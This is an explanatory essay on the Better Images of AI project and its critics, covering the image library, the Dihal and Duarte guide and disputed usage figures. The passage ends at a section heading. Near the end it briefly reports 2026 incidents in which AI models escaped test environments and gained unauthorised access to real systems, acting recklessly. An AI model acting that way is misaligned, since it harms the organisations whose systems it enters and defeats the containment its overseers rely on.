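# Better Images of AI: how Tania Duarte's project has been received and criticised

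## What the project is and what it asks of people who choose pictures

Better Images of AI is a non-profit collaboration, launched in December 2021, that campaigns against the familiar pictures of artificial intelligence (AI) as humanoid robots, glowing brains and streams of blue code. Most of the pictures it objects to are stock images, which are ready-made pictures licensed from a database for use on many subjects. An editor who searches such a database for "artificial intelligence" to illustrate a story about fraud-detection software gets a robot. The project offers a library of alternatives, free to reuse under Creative Commons licences as long as the user credits the artist. It also offers a short guide, which the project's leader, Tania Duarte, wrote with the researcher Kanta Dihal and published in January 2023.

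Duarte runs the project through We and AI, a UK non-profit that she founded in 2020 and that relies on volunteers. Before that she spent 30 years in consultancy, business and marketing, according to her biography at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *We and AI*, an entry in a directory of UK research bodies, describes the non-profit's mission as increasing public input into whether and how people use AI, especially from those who now have the least say. We and AI also runs community workshops, researches harm from chatbots and campaigns for public money to teach "critical AI literacy", the ability to question AI as well as use it. For Duarte, then, better pictures are a means to public participation, and the guide's argument is easiest to understand with that aim in mind.

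We and AI coordinates the project with two main partners. BBC R&D, the broadcaster's research and development department, contributed research, technical work and pictures. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge is the academic partner. The launch announcement, reprinted by the librarian Price (2021) in *New Resource*, also lists founding supporters who were to advise on the pictures, including the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Feminist Internet.

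### The library

The project started with what its announcement called its "first few images". Some dealt with computer vision and with software that processes human language, and others showed "click workers", the people who label the data from which AI systems learn. The library held 26 pictures by the time of the project's research workshops in 2022 and 36 by the end of that research, according to UKRI's *Better Images of AI*, the public record of the team's grant report to UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder. In November 2023 the team added 30 more and publicised one each day. That makes about 66, far fewer than a commercial stock database holds, though well-known newspapers have used them. The library still takes submissions, so the total is presumably higher now.

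Part of the 2023 growth came from AI4Media, a European research consortium, which commissioned three artists and held an open call. The 14 resulting pictures deal with human labour, power and the extraction of resources, subjects that robot pictures leave out. This choice of subjects reflects a view about which facts of AI deserve attention. The titles include *Humans Do The Heavy Data Lifting*, *Models Built From Fossils* and *Labour/Resources*.

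Artists donate most of the library's contents. Better Images of AI accepts submissions from students, amateurs and professionals in any country, and volunteers check each picture against the library's criteria. *Review of “Exploring metaphors of AI”* (2025), from the news site AIhub, notes that human artists made all the pictures.

### How Dihal and Duarte made the guide

*Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023) presents the results of a year-long study that Dihal led at the Leverhulme Centre. The UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council funded the study. In 2022 the team held four roundtables and four workshops with over 100 journalists, communications officers, marketers, academics, artists and people from the technical side of AI.

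The roundtables met online in groups of up to 20 and covered what people who use pictures need from them and how they choose them. In the workshops, participants went through the 26 pictures then in the library to work out which were useful, for what purposes, and what was missing. They found many gaps, and the guide ends with a list that includes pictures for children, pictures with people in them, and pictures of particular technologies such as biometrics and image recognition.

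Nobody in this study measured how ordinary readers respond to a picture. The roundtables covered audiences only through the responses that, in UKRI's record, "image users intend to invoke", and a press officer's hopes for a picture are poor evidence of its effect. The team came closest to the public at an event at the Manchester Science Festival, where BBC R&D asked children to draw AI and collected over a hundred drawings. Such drawings can show what children already imagine, but not whether they got it from a news picture, a film or a toy.

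The participants were also not a cross-section of picture users. In July 2022 two of the project's advisers, Chubb and Çetin, used a London School of Economics blog to invite applications to a study whose stated aim was to dismantle "dangerous misconceptions" about AI. Other participants came through the BBC's contacts. People who answered the blog's invitation were probably already tired of robot pictures. This matters little for a study of what professionals want from a picture library, but it makes the participants' agreement that existing pictures are harmful weak evidence of actual harm.

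Their testimony is better evidence on the narrower question of how much the stock pictures limit the people who have to choose them. A researcher from Nigeria who was asked to imagine an illustration for a report on African women in AI "basically drew a blank" and could think only of brains, neurons and the colour blue.

### Eight things to avoid

From these meetings and from earlier research, Dihal and Duarte drew up a list of eight elements that they advise against.

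| Element | Reason for avoiding it |
|---|---|
| The colour blue | It can seem male, clinical and distant, and it nudges people towards acceptance and resignation |
| Descending code | It recalls the *Matrix* films, in which AI enslaves humanity; anyone who misses the reference sees a wall of meaningless symbols |
| The human brain | It suggests that machines can do, or soon will do, anything a brain can |
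| Science fiction references | They feed expectations that come from films and games such as *The Terminator* instead of from real systems |
| White robots | They associate intelligence with being white and discourage other people from entering the field |
| White men in suits | They reinforce a stereotype of who controls AI and leave out developers, data labellers and miners |
| Anthropomorphism (showing a machine as a human being) | It hides the responsibility of the makers, as if the system acted by its own will, and it brings in stereotypes of gender and ethnicity |
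| Variations on Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* | The touching hands make AI look godlike and unknowable, and its developers divine |

The project objects to these images for different reasons. It lists brains and humanoid robots because they give a wrong idea of the technology, an objection that depends on a view of what AI can do that critics dispute. The objection to blue backgrounds concerns mood rather than accuracy. A photograph of a white executive in a suit may be accurate, but the objection is that such photographs leave other people out.

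Dihal and Duarte cite published scholarship for only four of the entries (blue, white robots, anthropomorphism and *The Creation of Adam*).

### Four criteria, and a story about farming

What should an editor look for instead? Dihal and Duarte name four criteria.

Honesty means showing only what the system can do, because a picture that exaggerates raises expectations the technology cannot meet. An article on medical AI should not show a humanoid robot with a stethoscope, since no such machine exists. Humanity means showing the people who make and use AI, including data labellers and ordinary users as well as engineers. Specificity means matching the picture to the technology, application or effect in the story, because "AI" covers many technologies, most of which do not involve robots.

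Dihal and Duarte give two versions of the remaining criterion, necessity. The guide's summary tells people not to use a picture of AI when the story is not about AI. The fuller version adds that even when a story is about AI, the AI may not be the most useful thing to show. They argue, for example, that a publication on AI in agriculture should draw on pictures of agriculture as much as on pictures of AI, and that a blend of the two will be more original and more accurate than a generic stock image.

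Suppose, to extend Dihal and Duarte's example, that a newspaper runs a story on software that finds diseased plants in drone photographs. The usual picture would be a white robot holding an ear of wheat. Under the necessity criterion, the editor first asks whether a good photograph of the field would do. If the story is about how the software works, the specificity criterion calls for a picture that shows image recognition, perhaps a row of plants seen from above with boxes drawn round the blighted leaves. To meet the honesty criterion, the editor would avoid the robot, and also a field of thriving plants unless the software has achieved that. To meet the humanity criterion, the picture could show the farmer checking a marked leaf against the real one, or the worker who labelled thousands of leaves so that the software could learn. The criteria can conflict, since a plain photograph of the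 field meets the necessity criterion but shows nothing about the software. Dihal and Duarte give no rule for ranking them, so the editor has to decide.

Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gives journalists on deadline much the same advice in the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?*. She suggests they first decide which kind of AI the story is about, then search for pictures from that field, and ask the writer for keywords, since the writer knows best what the system does.

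The guide's advice consistently favours pictures with a definite subject over abstract art. The first pictures that Dihal and Duarte criticise are "abstract, futuristic or science-fiction-inspired" ones, which they think hinder understanding of the effects AI already has on society and the environment. Better Images of AI (2023) repeated the warning in a statement that March. Some of the library's own pictures are far from literal. *Braided Networks 1*, by Jazmin Morris, shows a young woman whose braided hair forms the joints and links of a neural network, the web of connected units inside most current AI systems. A reader in a hurry could miss the point, but the picture does have a definite subject, the craft and complexity inside such a network.

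Others have since developed a downloadable set of techniques based on the guide's principles, and visitors to its launch could try them out alongside artists (Smith, 2025, *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI*).

### Why the pictures are supposed to matter

The advice assumes that a robot picture causes harm through several steps, and if any step is weak, the picture could do less harm.

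The project starts with the supply of pictures. In 2018 the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a joint project with the Leverhulme Centre, described how media outlets under financial strain fall back on a stock set of familiar, sensational pictures that they can use quickly. For stories on AI safety in Britain, the picture was usually of the Terminator. Mustaklem adds that photo libraries offer little else, and that newsrooms tend to separate picture staff from writers.

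Dihal and Duarte open their guide by stating that stock images "strongly influence" how non-experts think about a subject. They cite research in which non-experts equated AI with robotics or with the androids of science fiction. This research shows that the misunderstanding exists, but not that stock images cause it. Science fiction could also explain it, since Dihal and Duarte themselves write that the genre has shaped expectations of AI more than any single existing technology. For their argument to work, stock images must add something to what readers have already taken from films such as *The Terminator*, perhaps by attaching a film robot to a real product in a news report, which readers have more reason to believe. Counting robots in newspapers can't show whether this happens, because that depends on how the pictures affect readers.

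False beliefs, on this account, then misdirect fear and trust. People worry about imaginary machines and stay uninformed about real threats. A picture of a robot deep in thought can lead them to trust the software too much, while one of a robot with a gun can lead them to trust it too little. Wodecki, in *AI's image problem*, reports the project's view that robot pictures preserve public mistrust by playing on fears from 1980s action films. The Royal Society had similarly said that false fears could overshadow present problems such as bias and loss of privacy, that inflated hopes could end in a loss of public confidence, and that governments could regulate the wrong things. But its report drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts and was mostly about AI stories in general, including novels and films. The Leverhulme Centre was also involved in both documents, so their agreement is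 not independent confirmation.

The last link concerns power. Dihal and Duarte write that people who do not understand what AI is cannot argue for how it should or should not affect society. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia develop the point in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*. They argue partly by analogy with a media-literacy programme that strengthened adolescents' intention to take part in civic life, and "might suppose" that teaching people about AI would do the same. They also cite two victories over algorithms in Britain. The Home Office abandoned a discriminatory algorithm, and the government gave up using one to grade A-levels, the English school-leaving exams, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Yet by their own account the UK has had no nationwide AI-literacy programme. The A-level case suggests that people can fight an algorithm without knowing much about how it works,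 at least when it has given them the wrong grade. Understanding AI probably helps people argue better, and it may matter most where the harm is less visible.

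## Who uses the pictures and the guide, and how far the records can be trusted

Most of the evidence that people use the library comes from the team behind it. Much of it is in the grant record, UKRI's *Better Images of AI*, where grant holders naturally report their successes. But the record also names users, quotes emails and gives the source of the project's one large number, so an outsider can check at least some of its entries.

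### The users the team names

The table lists these users, with any tie to the project that the team discloses there or in the guide.

| User | Use the team reports | Tie to the project |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* | Regular use of the pictures | None stated |
| Deutsche Welle, the German broadcaster | Use of pictures added in 2023 | None stated |
| BBC | Journalists and editors use the guide, and more staff know of the library | Partner; gave staff time and over a dozen pictures |
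| Alan Turing Institute | Use of the pictures | Hosted a workshop and the guide's launch |
| University of Cambridge | Use of the pictures | Academic partner and grant holder |
| University of Edinburgh | Use of the pictures; a student says the press office treats the library as its "go-to source" | None stated |
| AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions | Use of the pictures | None stated |
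| National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency | Use of pictures added in 2023 | None stated |
| Arts and Humanities Research Council | Use at the launch of its Responsible AI Ecosystem programme | Paid for the study behind the guide |

Four of the nine rows list partners, hosts or funders of the project. Their use still counts, because it puts the pictures in front of readers such as the BBC's, but it is weak evidence that the project has persuaded outsiders.

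The team cites no article, date or picture for the newspapers, which matter most for reach. Wodecki also mentions *Time* and *The Washington Post*, but his article is based partly on an interview with Duarte, so he may have got the names from the project.

The team goes further and writes that these outlets use the library "instead of the standard white plastic androids and Terminators", so that millions of readers have seen better pictures. Checking this would require knowing how often the papers use the library and what they would have printed otherwise. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs* (2025), a study of 818 pictures in German print media, found that the dominant subject was people rather than robots. So at some papers, a library picture may replace a photograph of a person.

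### Uses that anyone can check

The best-documented press use is in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, an American magazine about the press. In July 2023 it published *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, advice for reporters by Sayash Kapoor, Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen, under a picture credited to the library, *Data flock (faces)*. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds reporting, republished the piece the same year, also with a credit to Better Images of AI. Two of the three writers were fellows of the Center, so the two uses are closely related.

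The Reuters Institute and Wodecki's magazine, *Capacity*, have also used pictures from the library. Both did so in articles about pictures of AI, where the library was an obvious source, so they are weaker evidence of what editors choose for an ordinary story on chatbots. Both articles open with the same collage, *Data is a Mirror of Us*. The library is so small that its own pictures could become familiar too.

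Wageningen University in the Netherlands has gone further than most users. Its advice page for people who need to illustrate their work, *How to depict artificial intelligence*, explains the guide's four criteria, sends readers to the library and shows four of its pictures with full credits. It also suggests searching with keywords unrelated to AI. Wageningen does not appear among the project's partners, so the page is good evidence that an outside institution has adopted both the guide and the library.

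Individual writers have found the library on their own. The author of the blog Thought Shrapnel came across it through an acquaintance and, in a September 2024 post titled *Better Images of AI*, promised to use its pictures with future writing on AI. In February 2025 another blogger, in a post also titled *Better images of AI*, called it "a handy resource". Two blog posts are a small sample, but neither writer had to report to a funder.

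Most of the other recent evidence concerns people who make new pictures. The techniques that Smith reported on in January 2025 come from AIxDESIGN, a community of artists, designers and researchers. Its handbook, *Archival Images of AI Playbook*, shows people how to remix material from digital heritage collections and includes briefs for image-makers. But AIxDESIGN is hardly an outside user. In *Image making briefs for better images of AI*, it describes We and AI as a collaborator and refers artists to the guide.

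Lupton (2026) published a booklet of collages about generative AI in February and named the project as her inspiration. She uses them to attack what she calls the "exploitative and extractive ethos" of the big AI companies. Her purpose is more openly political than an editor's usually is when looking for an illustration, but it fits the library's interest in labour and power.

### The figure of 261,000

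The team's largest claim is that publishers have used the pictures 261,000 times. The number comes from a Google News search for "better images of AI" in March 2024 and appears in two entries in the UKRI record. The entry on the whole library gives it as the number of search results, "all of which display at least one image from the database", while the entry on the 30 pictures added in November 2023 gives it as an estimated total of uses.

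The team may have meant old and new pictures together in both places, but anyone who reads only the entry on the new pictures will attribute the whole number to those 30. That would mean publishers used them about 1,700 times a day from the start of November to the end of March. Even spread over the whole library since its launch, the rate is more than 300 a day.

Probably nobody on the team looked at all those pages, since at ten seconds each that would take one person 725 hours, or about 18 working weeks. Google's result totals are also estimates, which can fall considerably when a user clicks through to the last page.

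The search could have inflated the count in several ways. The team does not say whether it searched for the exact phrase. If it did not, Google could have returned any story containing those common words, including reviews of phones that use AI to take better images. Even an exact search could return articles that discuss the project without showing one of its pictures. Republished articles also raise the count, since the CJR article and the Pulitzer Center's copy would count as two results. And if a news site repeats a picture credit beneath links to related stories, one use could produce hundreds of results.

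The same search leaves out print, television, lecture slides and most websites that are not news sites, such as Wageningen's. It also depends on how an editor words the credit. When AIhub published a summary of research by Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, it credited the artist for the photograph of a graphics chip at the top and gave the licence, but did not name the library. The search could find that page only because the article discusses the library. It would also miss an editor who followed the guide and commissioned a new picture.

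There is no reason to think these errors cancel out, so the figure is of little use even as a rough guide. The team could have made a better estimate with little effort by opening a couple of hundred results and counting how many showed a library picture. Download records from the library's own site would also have helped.

### Did the guide change what people do?

The team relies on a handful of cases as evidence of changes in behaviour, and it reported several of them only about six weeks after the guide came out.

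The clearest testimony comes from Joe Amditis, a news producer, who wrote on Twitter that he had "changed the entire design/style" of his e-book on ChatGPT because of the guide.

The team also reports that the Pulitzer Center replaced a human-like picture of AI because of the guide. It doesn't identify the picture or quote anyone at the Center. The Center later credited the library for a picture, which is consistent with the team's account, but the Center's staff may have taken that picture from CJR along with the article.

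The evidence from the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, is weaker. A contact there attended the launch, kept the guide on a desk and mentioned it to a colleague in communications. The colleague had already made an animation to launch an inquiry into autonomous weapons, and said the guide would have been very helpful. The team says this "strongly suggests" that she will work differently next time. She may, but the email shows only that she liked the idea of the guide after she had finished the animation.

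The team then overstates what CJR published. It says that Kapoor, Schellmann and Sen held up the project as an example of good practice, but they never name the project in the text of their article. They report a remark by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that many editors could choose better images and headlines. The team's account would be fairer if the words "better images" linked to the project's site, but the advice was still Mitchell's, and she went on to talk about headlines.

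Kapoor had objected to robot pictures before the guide existed. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2022) sets out common faults in AI reporting. The accompanying article, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, lists "suggestive imagery" among them, because a humanoid robot gives readers the false impression that AI tools have bodies. This supports the project's argument, since computer scientists outside the team were making the same one. It also makes Kapoor's later article poor evidence of the guide's influence, because Kapoor already held this view.

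#### The DeepMind library

The team's most ambitious suggestion is that the guide led DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to start "a similar image creation project". If this refers to Visualising AI, the free collection that DeepMind commissioned from artists, the guide can't have prompted it, because the guide came out later, in January 2023. Visuelle's *Visualising AI* (2022) described the collection on 28 June 2022, and an illustration for it by Schwenk (2022) went up on the photo site Unsplash on 20 June.

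The library opened in December 2021, so it could have influenced DeepMind before the guide could. Jonathan Fildes, a creative leader at the company, calls Duarte's project "brilliant" in a post about how DeepMind's collection began. But he credits his colleagues Gaby Pearl and Ross West with conceiving and leading the work, names Ruth Barnett as an inspiration, and does not mention the guide. The project's library now includes pictures from DeepMind's collection.

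DeepMind also has a better measure of demand than search results, because it counts downloads, and people choose which pictures to download. Google DeepMind's *Visualising AI* reports over 125 million views and 1 million downloads for more than 100 artworks by 13 artists. West and Pearl gave earlier figures of 100 million views and 850,000 downloads in Motionographer's *Visualising AI*. These are the company's own numbers, and a person can download a picture and never publish it.

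### Deadlines, supply and image generators

Duarte's view of progress is mixed. She told Wodecki that some larger media outlets now choose their pictures with care and have "really got the memo". They borrow techniques from the library's pictures and commission their own. Good pictures, she said, were "incredibly rare when we first started". If she is right, the library may influence big newsrooms mainly through the pictures they commission themselves, which a count of credits would miss. But she leads the campaign, and she gave Wodecki impressions rather than figures.

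She thinks things have got worse among bloggers and YouTubers. People who previously could not make pictures now use image generators, which reproduce the old clichés with small variations, such as an orange robot instead of a white one. Her example is Google's AI model Gemini. Google had published few pictures to go with it, so content creators generated robots to represent it, and these spread so widely that even professionals took them for official artwork.

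When Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute asked ChatGPT for a picture of recent developments in AI, it similarly produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. Maggie Mustaklem, whom Adami was interviewing in 2024, expects newsrooms to use such tools anyway because they are short of money and staff. She points out that the generators were trained on the same science-fiction pictures, so it takes a very critical eye to get anything else out of them.

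Mustaklem has no role in the project and first heard of it through a Cambridge seminar. She calls its work "incredible" and thinks it has been fairly successful, adding that *The Guardian* "sometimes seems" to use its pictures. But when a healthcare client needed pictures for its material on AI, she found nothing suitable in the library. She thinks the problem is too big for one non-profit to solve. A few dozen pictures cannot cover medicine, cars, farming and every other field that now uses AI, especially when each picture is supposed to be specific to its subject. Dihal and Duarte had already reported in the guide that they had no funding to meet the high demand for pictures and advice, especially from the Global South.

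More pictures would help only if someone looked for them in time. Mustaklem says it would be very unusual for a journalist or researcher to have a say in the final photograph. She wants writers and picture staff to plan the illustration while they plan the story. An editor on deadline usually goes to a stock database or a search engine instead. Vrabič Dežman argues that the ranking algorithms there keep familiar and sensational pictures dominant.

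## Objections to the project and the replies to them

No picture editor or AI-risk commentator (someone who argues that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe) seems to have published a criticism of Better Images of AI. The objections therefore come from people discussing pictures of AI in general, some of whom admire the project. They question whether other pictures would attract readers, whether pictures should be judged on accuracy, and whether robots are as misleading as the guide claims.

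### Would anyone stop to look?

One objection is that the picture at the top of a news story has to make people stop scrolling. If an accurate picture fails to do that, the article goes unread. As long as the article is sound, a picture of a silly robot that brings in ten thousand readers could leave more people well informed than an accurate picture that brings in fifty.

AI researchers raised parts of this argument in a conversation that AIhub (2022) published in April, four months after the library opened. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, said that robotics is fairly easy to illustrate because there is a robot to show. She said that much of AI is abstract, so pictures of it might have to be abstract too, and wondered whether the media would use them. Oskar von Stryk, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that a journalist wants a picture that attracts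 a general audience, "no matter if the relation to the article is relevant or not". He had stopped worrying much about technical errors in the press, which he thought were unavoidable, and cared more about whether an article took a positive view of AI.

Neither of them chooses pictures for a newspaper. Their host, AIhub, was sympathetic to the project, and the guide's closing pages link to it along with the project's partners. Hauert also partly answered her own question by pointing out that *The New York Times* has an artist who makes "really abstract pictures" for its articles, and that these pictures work.

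Still, von Stryk's account of what journalists want is plausible. According to the BBC's *Why Terminator*, a 2019 article on AI and the film series, the choice of photo directly affects how interested people are in a story, though journalism schools would strongly advise against misleading the public for clicks. When news outlets put Terminator stills on stories about minor advances, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson said in the article, she skips over them like adverts. Neil Lawrence, also a computer scientist, assumes they are clickbait. Bryson and Lawrence are hardly typical readers, and the guide cites a paper by Bryson, but their reaction suggests that a lurid picture can also put readers off.

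The specificity criterion is the obvious answer to the charge of blandness. A picture, whether of a robot or a diagram, is usually bland because it could illustrate any article. In Better Images of AI, Dihal and Duarte promise that specific pictures will be "much more captivating" than generic stock. They offer no test of this, but some of the library's pictures show how far it might be true.

Nacho Kamenov and the data-labelling organisation Humans in the Loop supplied a picture of a trainer instructing a worker who labels data, which Wageningen University (WUR) shows on its advice page. It would be exactly right for a story on data labellers. Mustaklem told the Reuters Institute that AI would probably look very different from the perspective of data labellers in Kenya, and she seems to have had this kind of picture in mind. But without its caption, it could show a training session in almost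 any office, so it may have little effect on a reader who isn't already interested.

*GPU shot etched 5*, by Fritzchens Fritz, is much more striking. It is a microscope photograph of a graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most large AI models run, and it looks like a satellite image of a big city. It shows a real object and might well catch people's attention. But AIhub put it at the top of Vrabič Dežman's 2025 summary of his research on how pictures circulate online. That research has almost nothing to do with chip design, so by the guide's own standard the picture was handsome but generic.

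The picture with a post on the blog Thought Shrapnel (2024) is harder to judge. It shows three versions of a photograph of a bowl of strawberries, a small bottle of milk and a single strawberry, each more pixelated than the last. It would suit a story about how software reduces a photograph to blocks of colour, but readers who saw it above a story on AI regulation would probably think the story was about food.

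The pictures that AI4Media commissioned have a related problem. They show things that almost every AI system depends on, so an editor could put Clarote's *Labour/Resources* above almost any story about AI. After a few years of this, it would be as generic as the stock picture of a robot.

Ordinary photography is a better solution. Editors have long experience of choosing attractive pictures of hospitals, farms and courtrooms, and commercial databases are full of them. An editor who applies the necessity criterion can often use one. Such a photograph might have helped Mustaklem's healthcare client, who found nothing suitable in the library.

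Stories about AI itself, such as a new model or method, remain difficult to illustrate. Von Stryk's approach would work for some of them. When photographers visit his laboratory, he puts up big screens that show how a robot perceives its surroundings, so the picture includes the software as well as the hardware.

None of this proves that the alternatives attract as many readers as pictures of robots do. A news site could test this by showing half its visitors a picture of a robot and the other half a picture of a wheat field, then comparing the clicks.

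### Is accuracy the right test?

The philosopher Alberto Romele accepts that stock pictures of AI are inaccurate, but doesn't think this is their main problem. In 2022 he examined two examples, both from publications on the ethics of AI. On the cover of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, a face made of digital particles merges into a circuit board. A European Commission web page on trustworthy AI showed a human hand and a robot hand meeting at a transparent screen. Both pictures suggest more progress than scientists have made, but Romele considers this inaccuracy too obvious to be of much interest.

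He also doubts that more accurate pictures would be enough. A diagram of a neural network depicts the technology closely but leaves out its place in society. A photograph of a drone shows where people use AI but doesn't show the AI inside it. Pictures of hopes and fears, such as the one with the robot hand, meet a need that the other kinds can't, so he doesn't expect them to go away. An editor who applied the honesty criterion strictly would stop using them.

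Romele's deeper complaint is that stock pictures close off disagreement. He draws on the French philosopher Jacques Rancière's idea that politics depends on what people can see and talk about, and on whose voice counts. Romele argues that stock pictures mark a gap between experts and everyone else. People can look at thousands of them without thinking critically about AI, and the repetition makes people less sensitive to the urgent issues and more resigned. When he searched Getty Images for facial recognition and AI, the top result was a businessman using the technology outdoors, with no hint that anybody objects to it. A search for war and AI produced robots in what looked like a post-apocalyptic scene. Neither the soothing first image nor the caricature of war gives people anything definite to argue about.

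Romele would like stock pictures to become more like what Rancière calls the "pensive image", which provokes thought without steering it towards a conclusion its maker intended. Rancière's example is Alexander Gardner's 1865 photograph of Lewis Payne, who had been sentenced to death. A viewer can't tell whether Gardner arranged the pose. Payne's clothes and posture look modern although the print is plainly old, and his eyes don't reveal what he feels. For AI, Romele suggests Fabien Zocco's *Black Box*, a sculpture of robotic black cubes that move slowly and mysteriously across the ground. He also suggests *Anatomy of an AI System*, in which Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler map the labour, data and raw materials behind an Amazon Echo speaker. People can read the map for its details, or stand back and feel dizzy at its size.

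Dihal and Duarte know this work, because they cite Romele when they advise against using blue. They adopt his point about the colour but not his argument about accuracy. Their warning against abstract pictures might even rule out Zocco's cubes.

Scotti (2024) writes in *What to Do with AI Images?* that AI seems "too fragmented, hidden, and invisible" for anyone to picture it adequately. She argues that a picture of an algorithm would be reductive, much as a photograph of a brain fails to do justice to the mind. She also doubts that openness about how a system works is enough to make people trust it, since most people board planes and undergo surgery without understanding either. If she is right, the project can't expect honest pictures alone to do much for public trust. She mentions Better Images of AI only in a neutral footnote.

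Scotti's own diagnosis partly answers the objection. She suspects that it makes little sense to talk about AI in general terms, and editors who follow the specificity criterion avoid doing so. Although nobody can photograph AI in general, a photographer can show a radiologist looking at a scan that software has marked.

Accuracy is also an easier standard to apply. An editor who is short of time can ask the reporter whether the system in the story has a body. Judging whether a picture will start a worthwhile disagreement is much harder, and Romele gives editors no procedure for it. The same picture can often meet both standards. A truthful photograph of a data labeller at work could start an argument about her pay, and Fritz's picture of a chip, which a viewer can take for a city, is arguably pensive already.

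Romele argues philosophically, without measurements, that stock pictures numb people, so this claim is no better supported than the guide's claim about the pictures' influence.

### Why the familiar pictures keep coming back

However good its images, the library would change little if nobody came across it. Vrabič Dežman, who builds on Romele's work, described in 2024 how the usual pictures stay in circulation. Poorly paid freelancers, mostly in the Global South, make pictures they expect to sell. Automated keywording on the stock platforms favours designs that already look like "artificial intelligence", and editors choose from what the platforms offer. Search engines place the big news sites near the top of their results, so anyone who looks up AI sees the same pictures again. Image generators add more of them.

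He concludes that "creating better visuals is not enough" and that the new pictures need to appear in the systems newsrooms already use. He wants the ranking algorithms changed so that the clichés don't drown out promising alternatives.

His paper appeared in a collection on AI hype in the journal *AI and Ethics*. We and AI, the organisation behind the project, edited the collection, and Duarte co-wrote its editorial. The organisation therefore helped to publish one of the clearest accounts of the project's limits. This connection is a reason to discount his praise of the library as "invaluable", but hardly his criticism of it.

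Vrabič Dežman maps the relations between freelancers, platforms, editors and search engines but doesn't follow particular pictures through the system, so it is hard to say how much of the pictures' sameness comes from search ranking and how much from editors' preference for robots. This matters for the remedy, because changing the algorithms would do little to change editors' taste.

Free licences don't solve the problem either, since many of the clichés are free. WUR's advice page includes a picture of touching hands and another of white robots sitting on laptops, presumably as examples of what to avoid, and both come from Unsplash. DeepMind also put pictures from its collection on Unsplash, where people were already searching, and a small library could do the same. The platforms can also change what they offer. Romele mentions that in 2016 Getty Images worked with the Women's Sport Trust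 on a collection meant to challenge the usual portrayal of female athletes.

### Do robots warn people of a real danger?

Dihal and Duarte wrote in January 2023 that pictures of humanoid robots can sow "misplaced fears about AI overthrowing or replacing humans". They called AI technologies "highly specialised" and wrote that AI "does not 'think'", because it is a program executing algorithms. Someone who worries about losing control of AI could object that a picture of a robot, though crude, at least alerts readers to a possible catastrophe, and that the guide asks editors to remove that warning as the danger grows.

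The guide's phrase "highly specialised" is now plainly wrong about the leading systems, and it was already doubtful when the guide came out, two months after ChatGPT. By 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks on a computer by itself.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which one of the company's Claude models reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Nine days before Anthropic published it, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

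In September Anthropic followed up with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what their developers wanted. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

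These incidents make "misplaced" too confident a word for the fear of losing control, though they don't show that AI is about to overthrow anyone. The word is also ambiguous. Dihal and Duarte may have meant that the fears are groundless or that people attach them to the wrong thing, and elsewhere they object more narrowly to the idea that human-like intelligence will arrive "imminently". The fear of being replaced is a separate issue. Von Stryk remarked that people who think of the Terminator may fear for their jobs if not for their lives. The fear for jobs can be reasonable even if the fear for lives isn't. The dispute over whether AI "thinks" is partly about the word, and a program executing algorithms can break into a company's network either way.

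#### Skynet and the android

The best defence of the *Terminator* comparison comes from two 2022 essays, neither of which mentions the project. The blogger skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, claims no expertise and reduces the concern to two premises, both found in the films: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Skynet, the military computer system that starts a nuclear war, attacks because it sees people as a threat, not because it hates them, and in the second film because they try to switch it off. skluug thinks that many who reject the comparison are trying not to sound crazy, and calls this motivated reasoning.

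The journalist Matthew Yglesias took up the argument that spring in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, but he defended only the comparison between AI risk and Skynet, which launches its missiles off screen. He wrote that the risk has "nothing to do with Schwarzenegger", who plays the android. When a BBC article pointed out that AI was a long way from controlling a body, he dismissed this as "a red herring". He also admitted that most people who saw the films once, 20 years ago, remember an android getting into fights.

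This is a bigger problem for pictures than for conversation, because a picture editor can't explain, as a speaker can, that the worry is about Skynet and not the android. Skynet is a computer network, and the well-known still from The Terminator shows the android, which Yglesias considers beside the point.

A defender of robot images could answer that the robot is a symbol, like the skull on a bottle of poison, which nobody takes literally. But the skull works because people use it only for poison. Editors have put robots above stories about chatbots, fraud-detection software and minor research results, so readers can't tell when the robot is a warning.

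Many of the people most worried about AI dislike these pictures too. In a 2018 interview that skluug quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI-risk commentator, complained about journalists who insist on putting the Terminator "on every single article". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, makes fun of articles that come with an "evil-looking robot carrying a weapon" in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It explains there that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns of an existential threat, told Fortson in an interview for *The Times* that he won't give an interview until the paper agrees not to use a Terminator, though a review of his book had recently appeared with one anyway.

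The Anthropic incidents closely fit the institute's description, since they involved software that had no body but had an internet connection it wasn't supposed to have. A picture of a humanoid robot above that story would lead readers to look for the danger in a walking machine rather than in what a program can reach over a network. Dihal and Duarte's warning that androids with guns give people the wrong idea of autonomous weapons also holds up. The weapons in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell made with the institute in 2017, are palm-sized drones.

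#### When the robot is the story

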